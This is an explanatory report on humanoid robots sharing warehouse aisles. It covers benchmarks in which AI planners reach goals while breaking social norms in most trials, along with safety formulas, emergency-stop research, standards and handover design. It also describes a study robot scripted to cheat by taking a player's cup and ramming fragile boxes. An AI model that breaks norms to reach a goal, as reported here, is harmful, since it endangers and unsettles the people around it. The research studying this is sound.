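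The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro on every scene. The models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials, followed the norm in only 24.7%, and did both in 20.3%. They broke the norm in seven in ten of the trials where they reached the goal.

Compliance rose to 43.9% when the prompt hinted at the general category, such as "traffic rules", and to 63.8% when it stated the rule itself. The pictures, goals and available actions stayed the same, so the models must have been able to comply in many of the scenes where they had failed to without a hint.

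Without a hint, the models never washed a dish after using it or put a shared object back, although they reached the goal in more than 60% of those trials. This may be because both duties arise at the end, when a model that follows instructions literally would already have done what it was told. That can't be the whole explanation, because the models also rarely stayed out of private rooms, a rule that applied during the task. They complied in 0.7% of those trials without a hint and in 71.3% with the rule stated.

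A warehouse would therefore gain a lot by writing familiar norms, even obvious ones, into the robot's constitution. But the models still broke the stated rule in more than a third of trials.

### Relevant facts helped more than general norms

A warehouse can't write down every norm, so the researchers also gave Gemini 3 Pro other kinds of help. The table shows its success rate with each.

| Help given | Reached the goal | Kept the norm | Did both |
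|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Category of norm | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| The rule itself | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |
| Description of relevant facts | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| Five general norms from a database | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| Hint generated from the picture | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |

The description listed objects, their states and their positions, without stating a norm or recommending an action. It worked almost as well as stating the rule, which suggests that Gemini already encoded most of the norms but had failed to identify which facts made them relevant. In the aisle, the humanoid's model might contain the information that people mind when others move their belongings, but the humanoid would still sweep the coat off the shelf if the model classified it only as an obstacle.

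A program chose the five general norms by searching a bank of 150,000 entries for the closest matches. They had almost no effect on compliance because the humanoid still had to do the hard part, which was recognizing when a norm applied. For example, a humanoid given a norm against moving people's belongings still has to work out that the coat on the shelf belongs to somebody.

Both results need some caution. A person wrote the descriptions and chose which facts to include, and that choice partly reveals the answer. If a description of a cluttered shelf mentions only a coat, a reader can infer that the coat matters. The researchers also did not check separately whether the five retrieved norms suited each scene, so it's unclear whether Gemini ignored useful norms or received useless ones.

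The *EGONORMIA* results help to explain the difference. When Rezaei and colleagues replaced the videos with a general description written by another model, GPT-4o's score fell from 39.8% to 21.0%. Putting a scene into words doesn't help by itself, so the benefit in *NormAct* probably came from the choice of facts. Retrieval worked better in *EGONORMIA*, but there the program retrieved examples from similar situations, and the question had already told the model to look for the appropriate action. These examples raised GPT-4o's score on held-out questions from 39.8% to 49.2%, while randomly chosen ones raised it only to 41.3%.

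A robot can't rely on a person to point out the relevant facts. For the last row of the table, the researchers trained a small model to look at the picture and the goal and write a short hint about the relevant evidence and the norm it suggested. The model identified the right norm in 67.3% of scenes and more than doubled Gemini's compliance. When the small model wrote the hint from the goal alone, Gemini did both things right in only 15.8% of trials, fewer than with no hint, so a hint that doesn't fit the scene can hurt performance.

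### Noticing the norm exposes the conflict

As the hints became clearer, the planners more often failed to reconcile the goal with the norm. A model labeled each failure by its cause. Across the three planners, these failures rose from 6.8% of trials without a hint to 18.0% when the hint gave the norm's category and 21.9% when it gave the rule. Failures to identify the norm fell from 47.3% to 32.8% and then 12.5%. Total failures still fell, from 79.7% to 49.4%.

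Clearer hints probably exposed more conflicts between norms and goals, rather than making the models worse at handling them. A planner that misses a norm has no conflict to handle, and each failure gets only one label, so the earlier mistake hid many of the conflicts. Once a carrier's planner identifies the norm against driving through the handover, it has to find another way to deliver the crate on time. It misses the goal if it waits until the crate is late, and breaks the norm if it drives through anyway.

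Gemini's results show the same shift. With the category hint, it reached the goal in almost every trial in which it kept the norm. With the rule stated, it kept the norm more often, but in 10.8% of all trials it kept the norm and failed to reach the goal. Rezaei and colleagues also found that mistakes about which norm should take priority made up a larger share of errors in better models, and an even larger share of people's errors.

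*NormAct* leaves out much of what makes the aisle difficult. Its tasks are short, its pictures are computer-generated and free of sensor noise, and the simulator carries out each action the model chooses.

### Learning a norm that exists nowhere else

A model can learn from books and websites that people queue for coffee, but not that staff in one café queue in a zigzag. To test whether models can learn such norms on the spot, Li and colleagues gave their simulated communities 50 arbitrary norms, which they call "silly rules". The rules are silly only in that nothing practical depends on their content. People enforce many rules like these, such as what to wear on one's head, and can take breaking them as seriously as breaking rules that prevent harm.

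The norms in *NormGym* come in four families:

- Access norms limit where an agent may go, for example by forbidding one of the exits.
- Procedure norms govern how or when it moves, such as always walking clockwise or alternating moves with pauses.
- Coordination norms set the shape of a queue.
- Allocation norms determine who gets a seat or a door, sometimes by the colour of the agents' shirts.

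The newcomer spends 200 steps among the other agents, at least one of which breaks the norm. A red X marks any violator, including the newcomer, for one step. After each step, the newcomer writes down what it thinks the norm is and how confident it is. It then acts on its final belief in new episodes, half in the same room and half in a different one. The shortest route always breaks the norm, so an agent that simply heads for its goal can't succeed by luck.

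In the same room, Claude Opus 5 completed its task without a violation in 55.3% of episodes, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. Opus 5's rate fell only to 51.3% in a different room, so most of what it had learned was about the norm and not the layout. Its success rate ranged from 69.4% for access norms to 30.3% for allocation norms.

When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its score rose from 44.0% to 90.7%, so most of its failures came from not having worked out the norm rather than from being unable to follow it. The score with a known norm is much higher than the 63.8% in *NormAct*. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ, but *NormGym* gives the newcomer an exact list of where everything is, while a planner in *NormAct* has to get this from a picture, which is where a description helped so much.

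People's best performance averaged 88.0%, but a typical person might not beat Opus 5. The 50 participants each tried two norms from a random set of 25, so about four people tried each norm, and Li and colleagues reported only the best result for each. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of four would succeed about 94% of the time. The 88.0% average shows that people can solve most of the tasks, which is what the researchers wanted to check.

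### What the models learned from

The models' beliefs improved quickly in the first 50 steps and then mostly stopped, even though the models kept breaking the norm and receiving penalties. The beliefs improved most after the newcomer's own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after watching others comply. People reported relying mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others and their own mistakes.

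In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six squares of someone from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, it saw other agents make 173 such moves without a penalty, but it revised its belief only when it received a penalty itself.

In this simulation, a single unpunished move is enough to rule out a ban, because every violation brings an immediate penalty. In a real warehouse, people let many violations pass. If each violation had an independent one-in-ten chance of drawing an objection, ten unpunished moves would cut the odds that a ban exists to about a third (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). After 173 such moves, the odds would be about 80 million times lower than at the start. Watching other people is therefore very informative even when enforcement is patchy.

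The models did better at telling norms from habits. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit that carried no penalty. The model never mistook the habit for the norm and kept its perfect score on six of the eight.

Learning is easier in the test than it would be in the aisle, because the norm never changes and everyone can see each penalty and the action that caused it. A worker in the aisle who frowns at a carrier might object to its speed, noise or load, or might be thinking about something else.

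### Teaching norms to a robot

The simplest fix is to tell the robot the norm, which roughly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. But someone has to know the norm well enough to state it, and people forget to mention what they take for granted.

In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (2020), Malle, Rosen and colleagues propose collecting norms systematically before the robot arrives. In one experiment, 80 people looked at pictures of places such as a library or a restaurant. They had a minute per picture to type what people are supposed to do there or what they are not allowed to do. Participants listed more prescriptions than prohibitions and agreed more about the prescriptions. As in Malle's other work, most prescriptions belonged to a single place, but more than half of the common prohibitions applied in at least two. For a particular robot, designers would also draw on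 manuals and interviews. The result is a starting list that grades each action in each context, from strictly forbidden to strictly required.

People from the place where the robot will work then correct the list by playing a game with the software. The robot proposes a plan in text or virtual reality, and they tell it if it has misjudged the context, missed a norm or given a norm the wrong strength. A nursing robot might start with the norm of being quiet in a patient's room, then learn that it should answer if the patient asks a question. In the aisle, the worker could tell the humanoid that her coat is not stock, or that keeping the door bay clear matters more than stacking neatly.

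Such a game is especially useful for teaching prohibitions. A robot rarely sees anyone break them, and the experiments suggest that people are less likely to think of them when they teach. In virtual reality, the robot can propose driving through the handover and be corrected without endangering anyone. Malle and colleagues said this design still needed a full test.

Training a model on some norms has so far done little to help it learn others. Li and colleagues trained a small model on 33 of their norms and tested it on the other 17. The most effective training, which combined choosing permitted actions with judging other agents' actions, raised the success rate from 0% to 13.7%. The model still learned almost nothing about a new norm from watching other agents, though a larger model might gain more from the training.

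People can also show a robot what to do. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), eight people taught a robot three manipulation tasks by guiding it by hand, using a joystick or making hand gestures. Guiding by hand gave the shortest demonstrations and the lowest workload. It also had the highest success rate on the tasks that depended most on contact or on the angle of the object, while the joystick worked best for picking up a peg. Guiding the humanoid's arms might be a good way to teach it how to present a box. But this study was about skills, and a robot can copy a movement without learning which parts are compulsory. If the demonstrator holds the box at chest height, the robot can't tell whether that is a norm, a personal preference or a result of the demonstrator's height.

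Some methods infer prohibitions from demonstrations by identifying places where a competent person gave up an advantage for no visible reason. If staff always walk around an empty patch of floor when crossing it would save five seconds, the patch is probably off limits. This works only if the demonstrators had a reason to cross it. A robot that has never seen anyone in a hurry near the handover would have no evidence from detours that driving through it is forbidden.

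## What keeps a humanoid from injuring people nearby?

A robot that learns local norms will get some of them wrong, so the people near it have to be protected by safety limits that hold whatever it has learned. Engineers have two established ways to protect people who share a workspace with a robot. The robot can stop before it reaches them, or move gently enough that contact does no damage. Both methods work well for an arm bolted to the floor, but they rely on a stopped robot being harmless, and a humanoid that loses power falls over.

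### Keeping a distance that depends on speed

Speed and separation monitoring keeps a robot far enough from a person that it can always stop before they touch. The necessary distance changes from moment to moment, as *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* explains, because it depends on how fast each is moving towards the other. The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification of 2016 for robots that work alongside people:

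S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Here v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot towards each other, T_r is the time the system takes to react, T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop, and S_s is the distance it covers while stopping. C allows for how far a hand or arm can reach in before the sensors detect it, and Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in locating the person and the robot.

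Suppose the worker walks towards the humanoid at 1.6 metres per second while it walks towards her at 1.0. The humanoid takes 0.1 seconds to react, then another 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres to stop. She covers 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 metres before it stops. It covers 0.1 metres while reacting and 0.2 while braking, so the separation needed is 1.1 metres plus allowances. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) put the allowances for a small fixed arm at 12 centimetres in total. The same allowances would bring the humanoid's separation to 1.22 metres.

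A slower robot may come closer, because it needs less time and less floor to stop. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) uses the same rule in reverse, to find the highest speed allowed at a given distance. For a robot that brakes steadily at a rate a, and with the allowances left out, that speed is

v = √(v_h² + (aT_r)² + 2aS) − aT_r − v_h

With the humanoid's braking rate of 2.5 metres per second squared, its speed limit is 1.0 metre per second at a distance of 1.1 metres, 0.52 at 0.6 metres and 0.18 at 0.3 metres. Below 0.16 metres, the humanoid must already be standing still.

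The formula protects the worker only if its inputs are worst-case values. According to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, the reaction time has to include the slowest run of the software and the effects of hardware faults. This caution slows production. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), production took 11% longer with a stop zone that grew and shrank with the robot's speed than it would have with no stops for people. Some stops are also unnecessary, which Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, attribute to the usual assumption that a person keeps walking at constant speed. Their control barrier function also uses the person's acceleration to predict how close the person and robot will come, but they tested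 it on a fixed arm, which doesn't have to keep its balance as a humanoid does.

### Limiting force on contact

Distance rules of this kind don't allow a humanoid to hand something to a worker while it is moving, because its hands have to come within centimetres of the worker's. Power and force limiting, the other established protection, lets a moving robot touch a person if the contact is gentle enough. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), the report of a study group at the engineering association IEEE, says that ISO/TS 15066 sets the contact limit for each region of the body at the onset of pain. Contact normally starts to hurt before it injures, so these limits include some margin.

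A robot's controller needs a speed, not a force. To get one, engineers treat the body region as a spring with stiffness k. Pressing it until the force reaches the limit F stores an energy of F²/2k, and the collision must not deliver more than that. If m_r is the moving mass of the robot's arm and m_h that of the body region, the highest permitted speed is

v = F / √(μk), where μ = m_r m_h / (m_r + m_h)

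In an illustrative case, using round numbers that don't come from the specification, a body region has a force limit of 150 newtons, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a moving mass of 40 kilograms. The energy limit is 0.45 joules, so an arm with a moving mass of 4 kilograms may touch the region at up to 0.5 metres per second. If the arm also carries a 10-kilogram box, the speed limit drops to 0.3 metres per second. Padding that reduces the contact stiffness to a quarter doubles the allowed speed, but nearly all current humanoids have shells of metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic.

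The limits don't transfer easily to humanoids. They cover contact that is part of the job, such as a touch during a handover, but not a humanoid bumping into a passerby. The specification also covers only single arms on steady bases. Prather and Keller consider the right limits completely unknown for a humanoid, which might hit a person with an elbow, a knee and its chest at once.

### What happens when the power goes off

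A fixed arm is safe without power because brakes lock its joints in place. Its emergency stop can therefore cut the power by opening a pair of heavy-duty switches. In a Siemens reference design that works this way, the whole chain from the red button to the switches has a probability of dangerous failure of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or about one dangerous failure in 136 million hours.

A dynamically stable humanoid has no safe state without power. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, call this the fail-passive gap. Locking the joints doesn't solve the problem, because a humanoid that freezes mid-stride may still topple.

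An 80-kilogram humanoid whose centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor releases up to

E = mgh = 80 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 700 joules

when it falls. Only part of that would go into a person underneath, but the total is more than 1,500 times the 0.45 joules in the contact example. If the humanoid is 1.8 metres tall and falls stiffly, like a pole pivoting at its foot, its head hits the floor at about 7.3 metres per second. The average humanoid in the database that Prather and Keller use is smaller, at 163 centimetres and 66 kilograms. With its centre of mass halfway up, it would still release about 530 joules.

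A falling humanoid can also reach beyond the protective distance. A worker 1.3 metres away satisfies the formula, including its allowances, but a humanoid 1.8 metres tall can still land on her. Prather and Keller sketch a different zone, with a radius equal to the robot's height and a shape that shifts with its direction of travel. Whenever a person enters the zone, the robot would stand nearly motionless with both feet down, posed so that any fall would be away from the person. They offer this as an illustration, not a proposed rule. In the 2-metre aisle, such a zone would reach from shelf to shelf, so the humanoid could not take a step while anyone was passing.

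### Stopping without falling

An emergency stop for a humanoid therefore has to end in a balanced stance, which takes both time and floor space. The capture point is the spot where a walking robot must put its foot in order to come to rest in one step. In the simplest model of walking, it lies ahead of the centre of mass by

v√(h/g)

where v is the walking speed, h is the height of the centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For the humanoid at 1 metre per second, that is about 30 centimetres. If the worker's foot is already there, the humanoid has to recover some other way or fall.

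Ding and colleagues point out two further differences from ordinary machines. Braking harder is not always safer, because stopping too sharply can tip the robot over. Stopping time also depends on where the robot is in its stride. With both feet on the floor, a humanoid can slow down quickly, but with one foot in the air it has to finish the step first. Any protective distance therefore has to allow for the longest stopping time.

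One experiment measured how quickly a humanoid can stop when someone enters its work area. A Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid, picked up and put down a small cube in a work cell of 3 by 1.5 metres. Conveyors closed off most of the cell, and a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone crossing it, guarded the open side. A certified safety controller sent the order to stop over a wireless link. Detection, decision and transmission together usually took about a tenth of a second or less, and the robot then took between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds to stop. The worst case was about 1.1 seconds in all, but it would be nearer 1.3 if the message took the full 192 milliseconds that the controller allows before it treats the link as lost.

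If the humanoid in the aisle also needed a full second to stop from 1 metre per second, the worker would cover 1.76 metres before it stopped, and the humanoid would cover 0.6. Its protective distance would be almost 2.4 metres instead of 1.1, before any allowances.

Ding and colleagues also deliberately broke the wireless connection in twelve trials, three for each of four methods, such as switching off the access point. The G1 came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. Twelve stops without a fall are too few to rule out a fall rate as high as one in five. The team plans to measure reliability, and stopping distance at different speeds, in a later study.

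The certified equipment does not include the robot itself. The G1's onboard computer has no safety rating, and nobody has established how often its balancing software fails. The humanoid relies on a wireless message and a learned skill in place of the Siemens reference design's two switches, which have a known failure rate. Ding and colleagues therefore do not claim that the complete system could pass certification.

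### Predicting whether a stop will work

Software can also check in advance whether a humanoid could make an emergency stop safely. The monitor described in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses the probability that the robot's stopping routine, if started from its current posture and motion, would reach a stable stance without a fall, a forbidden collision or an overextended joint. If that probability drops below a threshold the designer has chosen, the monitor starts the stop automatically, before the robot reaches a state where it can't avoid falling. A higher threshold gives more protection but interrupts the robot more often.

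Sun and colleagues trained the monitor in simulation because a wrong guess on a real robot could cause a crash. They loaded states recorded from a real robot, ran the stopping routine from each and noted whether it succeeded. The routine succeeded from nearly all ordinary states, which taught the monitor little, so later rounds concentrated on the kinds of state that the monitor had misjudged. The team then ran the monitor on a real G1. Its estimates hold only for one stopping routine and one known task, so a supplier that updates the routine would have to retrain the monitor.

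A humanoid cannot always stop upright. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) lists fast runs, sharp turns and moments with both feet off the ground as cases where forcing an upright stop can be worse than a controlled fall. Its system estimates whether the robot can still stop on its feet and switches to a falling routine if not. In simulation, the G1 humanoid stopped successfully from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states, all taken from recorded movements unlike those in its training. When the system judged that an upright stop would work, it was right 99.78% of the time.

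A humanoid that made one emergency stop per shift and failed 3.6% of the time would fall about once every 28 shifts. Warehouse work probably involves easier states than these recordings do. But even with a failure rate a hundred times lower, a company with 100 humanoids would still have about one fall every 28 shifts.

A more cautious option is to restrict how the robot moves. Some whole-body controllers, which coordinate all the joints at once, permit only movements from which the robot could still catch itself with one step. Prather and Keller consider this a useful minimum, though it doesn't measure how close the robot is to falling. It also doesn't help if the power fails, because the robot needs power to take that step.

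### Collapse, wheels, fences and safety computers

Other remedies are meant for times when the balancing software fails. One is to control how the robot falls. A Wall Street Journal report from a Chicago trade fair, carried by Mint, describes the approach of Neura Robotics, a German company whose two-legged 4NE1 weighs 176 pounds (80 kilograms). If a knee joint stops responding, the robot tries to recover its balance. If it can't, it folds down onto itself like a building in a demolition, according to the company's founder, David Reger.

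A vertical collapse keeps the robot from reaching a person a metre and a half away. It doesn't reduce the 700 joules of energy in the fall, although joints that resist on the way down can absorb some of it. The robot may still trap whatever is beneath it, and Prather and Keller mention pets, toddlers and elderly people. They grade emergency behaviour in levels. At level 0 the robot cuts its power immediately, at level 1 it brakes its joints, at level 2 it curls up, and at level 3 it looks around and chooses the safest way down. At level 4 it always moves so that a sudden power loss would endanger nobody. Neura's collapse resembles level 2, but the evidence for it is the founder's description, which is much weaker than a published test with measured impact forces.

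A broad wheeled base removes most of the risk of a humanoid falling. Dexmate, a Californian company, mounts long arms on a wheeled base that holds the battery and electronics, and its co-founder Yuzhe Qin told the newspaper that the robot "will not fall". He is largely right, because a robot on a broad base stays up without power unless a load or a push tips it. If the robot weighs 100 kilograms and its centre of mass is 0.3 metres behind the front edge of its base, a load held 0.6 metres beyond that edge has to exceed 50 kilograms to tip it forwards. A maker can calculate and test this limit, and cutting the power is once again a safe response. The robot can't handle stairs or rough ground, but that hardly matters in a warehouse with flat floors. Robots that balance on two wheels still fall without power, as walking humanoids do.

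Fences have the longest track record. Agility, a company in Oregon, supplies an auto-parts factory with two-legged robots that work inside a Plexiglas cage. If the cage can withstand a falling robot, the people outside are safe whatever the software does. But with a cage, the worker could no longer take a box from the humanoid's hands. The humanoid would have to leave it on a shelf or a conveyor for her to collect, which is slower and removes one of the main reasons for having a humanoid in the aisle.

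Safety computers run separately from the AI that directs the robot. Nvidia has announced one for humanoids that interprets sensor data about possible hazards and stops the robot when conditions are unsafe. Fort Robotics, in Philadelphia, sells controllers that combine the robot's own sensors with others around the workspace. Such a computer could detect a worker whom the robot's main model had missed. But it can't keep the robot upright, so the robot still relies on its balancing software when it receives a command to stop. The companies' descriptions of these products don't show how often they fail to detect a person.

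A wheeled base seems the best choice for the aisle as it is now, because it permits handovers and engineers can apply the distance and contact limits to it with little change. A warehouse that needs a legged robot would do better for now to keep people out of the area where the robot could fall.

### What the standards cover

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for manufacturers, and Part 2 is for the companies that install robots in a workplace. The current edition appeared in 2025 after nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The new edition states explicitly what safety-related control systems must do, which the 2011 edition often only implied. It also introduces classes of robot with tests for each, and adds cybersecurity requirements and the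 rules on distance and contact from ISO/TS 15066.

*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the two editions. Manufacturers now also have to consider misuse they could reasonably foresee. The list of exclusions is longer and more precise, and includes medical robots, household products, service robots that deal with the public, and applications on mobile platforms.

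Existing safety standards do not fully cover walking humanoids. BSI's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, a British standards body notice about a proposed standard, explains that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that have to balance, and the one for personal care robots does not apply in industry.

The proposed standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. It covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced, with any number of legs, wheels or arms. ISO limits it to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so it would apply to the aisle but not to a shop or a home. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, so it apparently wouldn't cover a humanoid that someone steers remotely, although such a robot can topple just as easily. A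 second part, on installing these robots, is to follow.

In mid-2026 the text was a committee draft under review by the experts on ISO's robotics committee. Carole Franklin of the American trade association A3 told ZDNet Korea (2026) that the project was approved in May 2025 with a 36-month schedule, and that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part. She expects publication around May 2028. Until then, companies have to use existing standards that don't quite fit.

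Prather and Keller found that existing standards share no definition of stability, and that no published standard sets out a way to test a humanoid's balance. The American standard R15.08-1 is the only one they found that does not exclude legged robots, and it covers tipping only when a load is too heavy or too far from the base. They suggest tests in which the robot withstands pushes, walks on uneven ground, carries loads, hands objects to a person and recovers from a fall. They acknowledge that a robot could pass all of these tests and still fall in a situation that nobody tested.

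Prather and Keller also question the usual way of rating safety systems, by dangerous failures per hour. That measure suits parts that wear out, such as switches, but a humanoid can fall even when every component is working, for example because it stepped on a loose strap or someone leaned on it. They would instead measure how often the robot succeeds in defined situations, much as engineers assess automated cars. It would then be hard to choose the situations and to decide whether a 99.9% success rate is good enough near people.

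Academic research may not provide answers quickly. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025. Most were about physical safety and far fewer were about standards. Researchers were also slow to apply existing standards.

### Injuries and near misses

The Mint report mentions two recent mishaps that spread widely online. In one, a humanoid danced uncontrollably in a restaurant. In the other, a humanoid kicked a small child during a performance in China. Both happened among members of the public rather than on a factory floor, so ISO 25785-1 would not apply, and neither involved a fall. A protective distance would have prevented the kick by keeping the child far enough away for the robot to stop in time.

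Humanoid makers say they know of no serious injuries or deaths caused by humanoids, but they have an interest in saying so and can speak only for the cases they have heard of. The kick shows that humanoids already strike bystanders, though the report does not describe the child as seriously hurt. Michele Silva, of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore, warns that a robot that loses power "can fall over and crush you". Some models now weigh nearly 200 pounds, or about 90 kilograms.

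Even a record with no injuries would be weak evidence of safety without a count of the hours that humanoids have spent close to people. To show with 95% confidence that serious injuries happen less than once in a million hours, the makers would need about 3 million of those hours without one, not counting time that robots spend behind Plexiglas. That is a year of full-time work for 1,500 humanoids, all of them close enough to fall on a person.

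## What conduct do people expect of a robot colleague?

A humanoid can stay within every limit on speed, distance and force and still be hard to work beside. If a worker can't tell which of two boxes the robot is reaching for, she has to wait until its hand gets there. If it lets go of a box too late, she has to tug at it. People also mind conduct that does them no physical harm, such as making a loud noise in a room where everyone else is quiet.

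### Reaching for one of two boxes

A robot's motion is legible if an observer can quickly and confidently infer the robot's goal from it, and predictable if it is what an observer who already knew the goal would expect. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) showed in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* that legibility and predictability can conflict. Roboticists had often assumed that a robot which moves as expected also makes its intentions clear.

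Suppose two boxes stand 30 centimetres apart on a shelf. The humanoid's hand starts 60 centimetres in front of the shelf, midway between them, and its planner has chosen the box on the right. The predictable reach is a straight line, but a third of the way along it the hand has moved only 5 centimetres to the right, so the worker can hardly tell which box it is heading for.

Dragan and Srinivasa assume that people expect efficient movement, so a path becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises. If the cost is simply length, the worker's belief that the hand is going to the right-hand box is roughly

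P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(L − R)/s))

where L and R are the hand's remaining distances to the left and right boxes, and s sets how much wasted movement she would put up with before changing her mind. With s at 5 centimetres, the straight reach gives 67% at that point. If the hand instead swings out until it is directly in front of the right-hand box, the remaining distances are 50 and 40 centimetres, and her belief rises to 88%. The detour adds only 3 centimetres. But had she known the goal beforehand, she would have thought this path about half as likely as the straight one, so the more legible reach is also the less predictable.

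*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how a planner can score a whole reach by averaging P over time, with extra weight on the early moments. The planner then searches for the path with the highest score.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the idea on 432 people online, some of whom stopped a video as soon as they knew which object a hand or a moving dot was going for. On a score that rewarded early correct answers, legible reaches averaged 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would have earned 2.5. The type of path explained only about 2% of the variation. In a second experiment, which used only the dot, larger detours helped up to a point. Beyond that point, people became less confident, and more of them suspected that the dot was heading for neither object.

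*Through the Clutter* (2024) notes that much of the early testing relied on videos and tidy scenes. Some evidence comes from live work. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues found that people collaborated more fluently with a robot that moved legibly than with one that moved predictably. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), people shared control of a robot with software that inferred their goal. Legible motion lengthened the task from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds but cut the users' effort by 27%. A warehouse would probably accept that delay when a worker is waiting for a box, but has no reason to when nobody is watching.

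It is more useful for the carriers to show which side they will pass on than where they are going, because a worker can already see that a carrier coming down the aisle is heading for the other end. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026), 45 people repeatedly passed a wheeled robot in a hallway. When the robot's motion showed its passing side rather than its destination, they walked more smoothly and found the robot more competent and less tiring to deal with.

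In a study of distraction with another 45 people, legible motion still made their walking smoother, but their ratings of the robot did not consistently improve. Distraction corresponds to a larger s in the formula above. With s at 20 centimetres, the swing to the right raises the worker's belief to only 62%, compared with 54% for the straight reach.

### A handover in five steps

**Approach.** The humanoid should come from where the worker can see it and stop where she can take the box without stretching. In *How May I Serve You?* (2006), Dautenhahn, Walters and colleagues had a robot bring something to seated people, most of whom preferred it to come from the left or right rather than from straight ahead. A worker standing at a shelf may feel differently, but an approach from behind would startle her.

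**Gaze.** The humanoid should look at the worker, then at the place where the box will change hands. In *Meet Me Where I'm Gazing* (Moon, Troniak and colleagues, 2014), a two-armed wheeled robot handed water bottles to 102 people, who reached out sooner when it looked at the handover point. The humanoid's gaze also has to match its reach. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) warns that the two may point to different people. With two workers in the aisle, both might then grab the box, or each might leave it to the other.

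**Offer.** The same paper gives the example of an arm whose movement doesn't show whether it will hand over a cup or set it down. The humanoid can avoid this ambiguity by extending the box towards the worker's hands instead of the shelf, then holding it still with a free side facing her.

*Grip Forces and Load Forces in Handovers* (Chan, Parker and colleagues, 2012) measured how people release an object when they hand it to someone. The giver loosens their grip roughly in proportion to the weight the receiver takes, and keeps a slight hold until the receiver is supporting almost all of it. A 5-kilogram box weighs about 49 newtons, so once a worker is lifting with 25 newtons, a humanoid should have relaxed its grip by about half. The giver is mainly responsible for not dropping the object, while the receiver sets the pace. A robot that copies this rule also needs to check that the worker's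 hands are on the box, because the load on the robot's fingers falls in the same way if the box catches on the edge of a shelf.

After letting go of the box, the humanoid should draw its hands back slowly, clear of the worker's arms, before it turns or takes a step. A quick retreat could knock the box, and the worker may still be adjusting her grip.

### A robot that cheats

Lawrence, Azizi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Robot Norm Violations on Participants’ Trust, Discomfort, Behaviour*, a study in *ACM Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction*, recruited 62 people to play a scavenger hunt against a one-armed wheeled robot called Fetch. Player and robot took turns to find objects, five turns each, and the players believed that every object they found would earn them two dollars. The researchers assigned people at random to a robot that kept the norms or one that broke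 four of them:

- It rammed two boxes marked "fragile" to get at an object behind them.
- It carried on searching into the player's turn.
- It made a loud noise, although the players had heard that researchers nearby needed quiet.
- It took a cup from the player's bin and counted it as its own.

*The Unspoken Rules of Engagement* (Lawrence, 2023), an earlier account of the experiment, gives the scores for the 60 people with usable data, 30 in each group. The fourth column below shows each gap in standard deviations, calculated from the published averages and spreads. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

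| Measure (possible scores) | Norms kept | Norms broken | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (5–25) | 14.65 | 12.57 | 0.5 | 0.046 |
| Discomfort (6–30) | 11.55 | 14.80 | 0.8 | 0.0025 |
| Enjoyment (9–45) | 37.58 | 35.03 | 0.5 | 0.042 |
| Competence (5–25) | 18.94 | 17.87 | 0.3 | 0.183 |
| Warmth (5–25) | 13.23 | 13.30 | 0.0 | 0.933 |
| User experience (8–40) | 30.45 | 28.97 | 0.3 | 0.195 |

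The difference in discomfort is the best-supported result. With six comparisons, a cautious p-value threshold for each would be about 0.008, and only the discomfort result meets it. The 2025 article also describes perceived competence as compromised, but in the thesis that difference could easily be due to chance.

Losing may explain some of the rest. The robot that broke norms often won by stealing the cup, while players facing the honest robot usually won. Players who lost, apparently at a cost of two dollars, had reason to enjoy the game less, whatever they thought of the robot's behavior.

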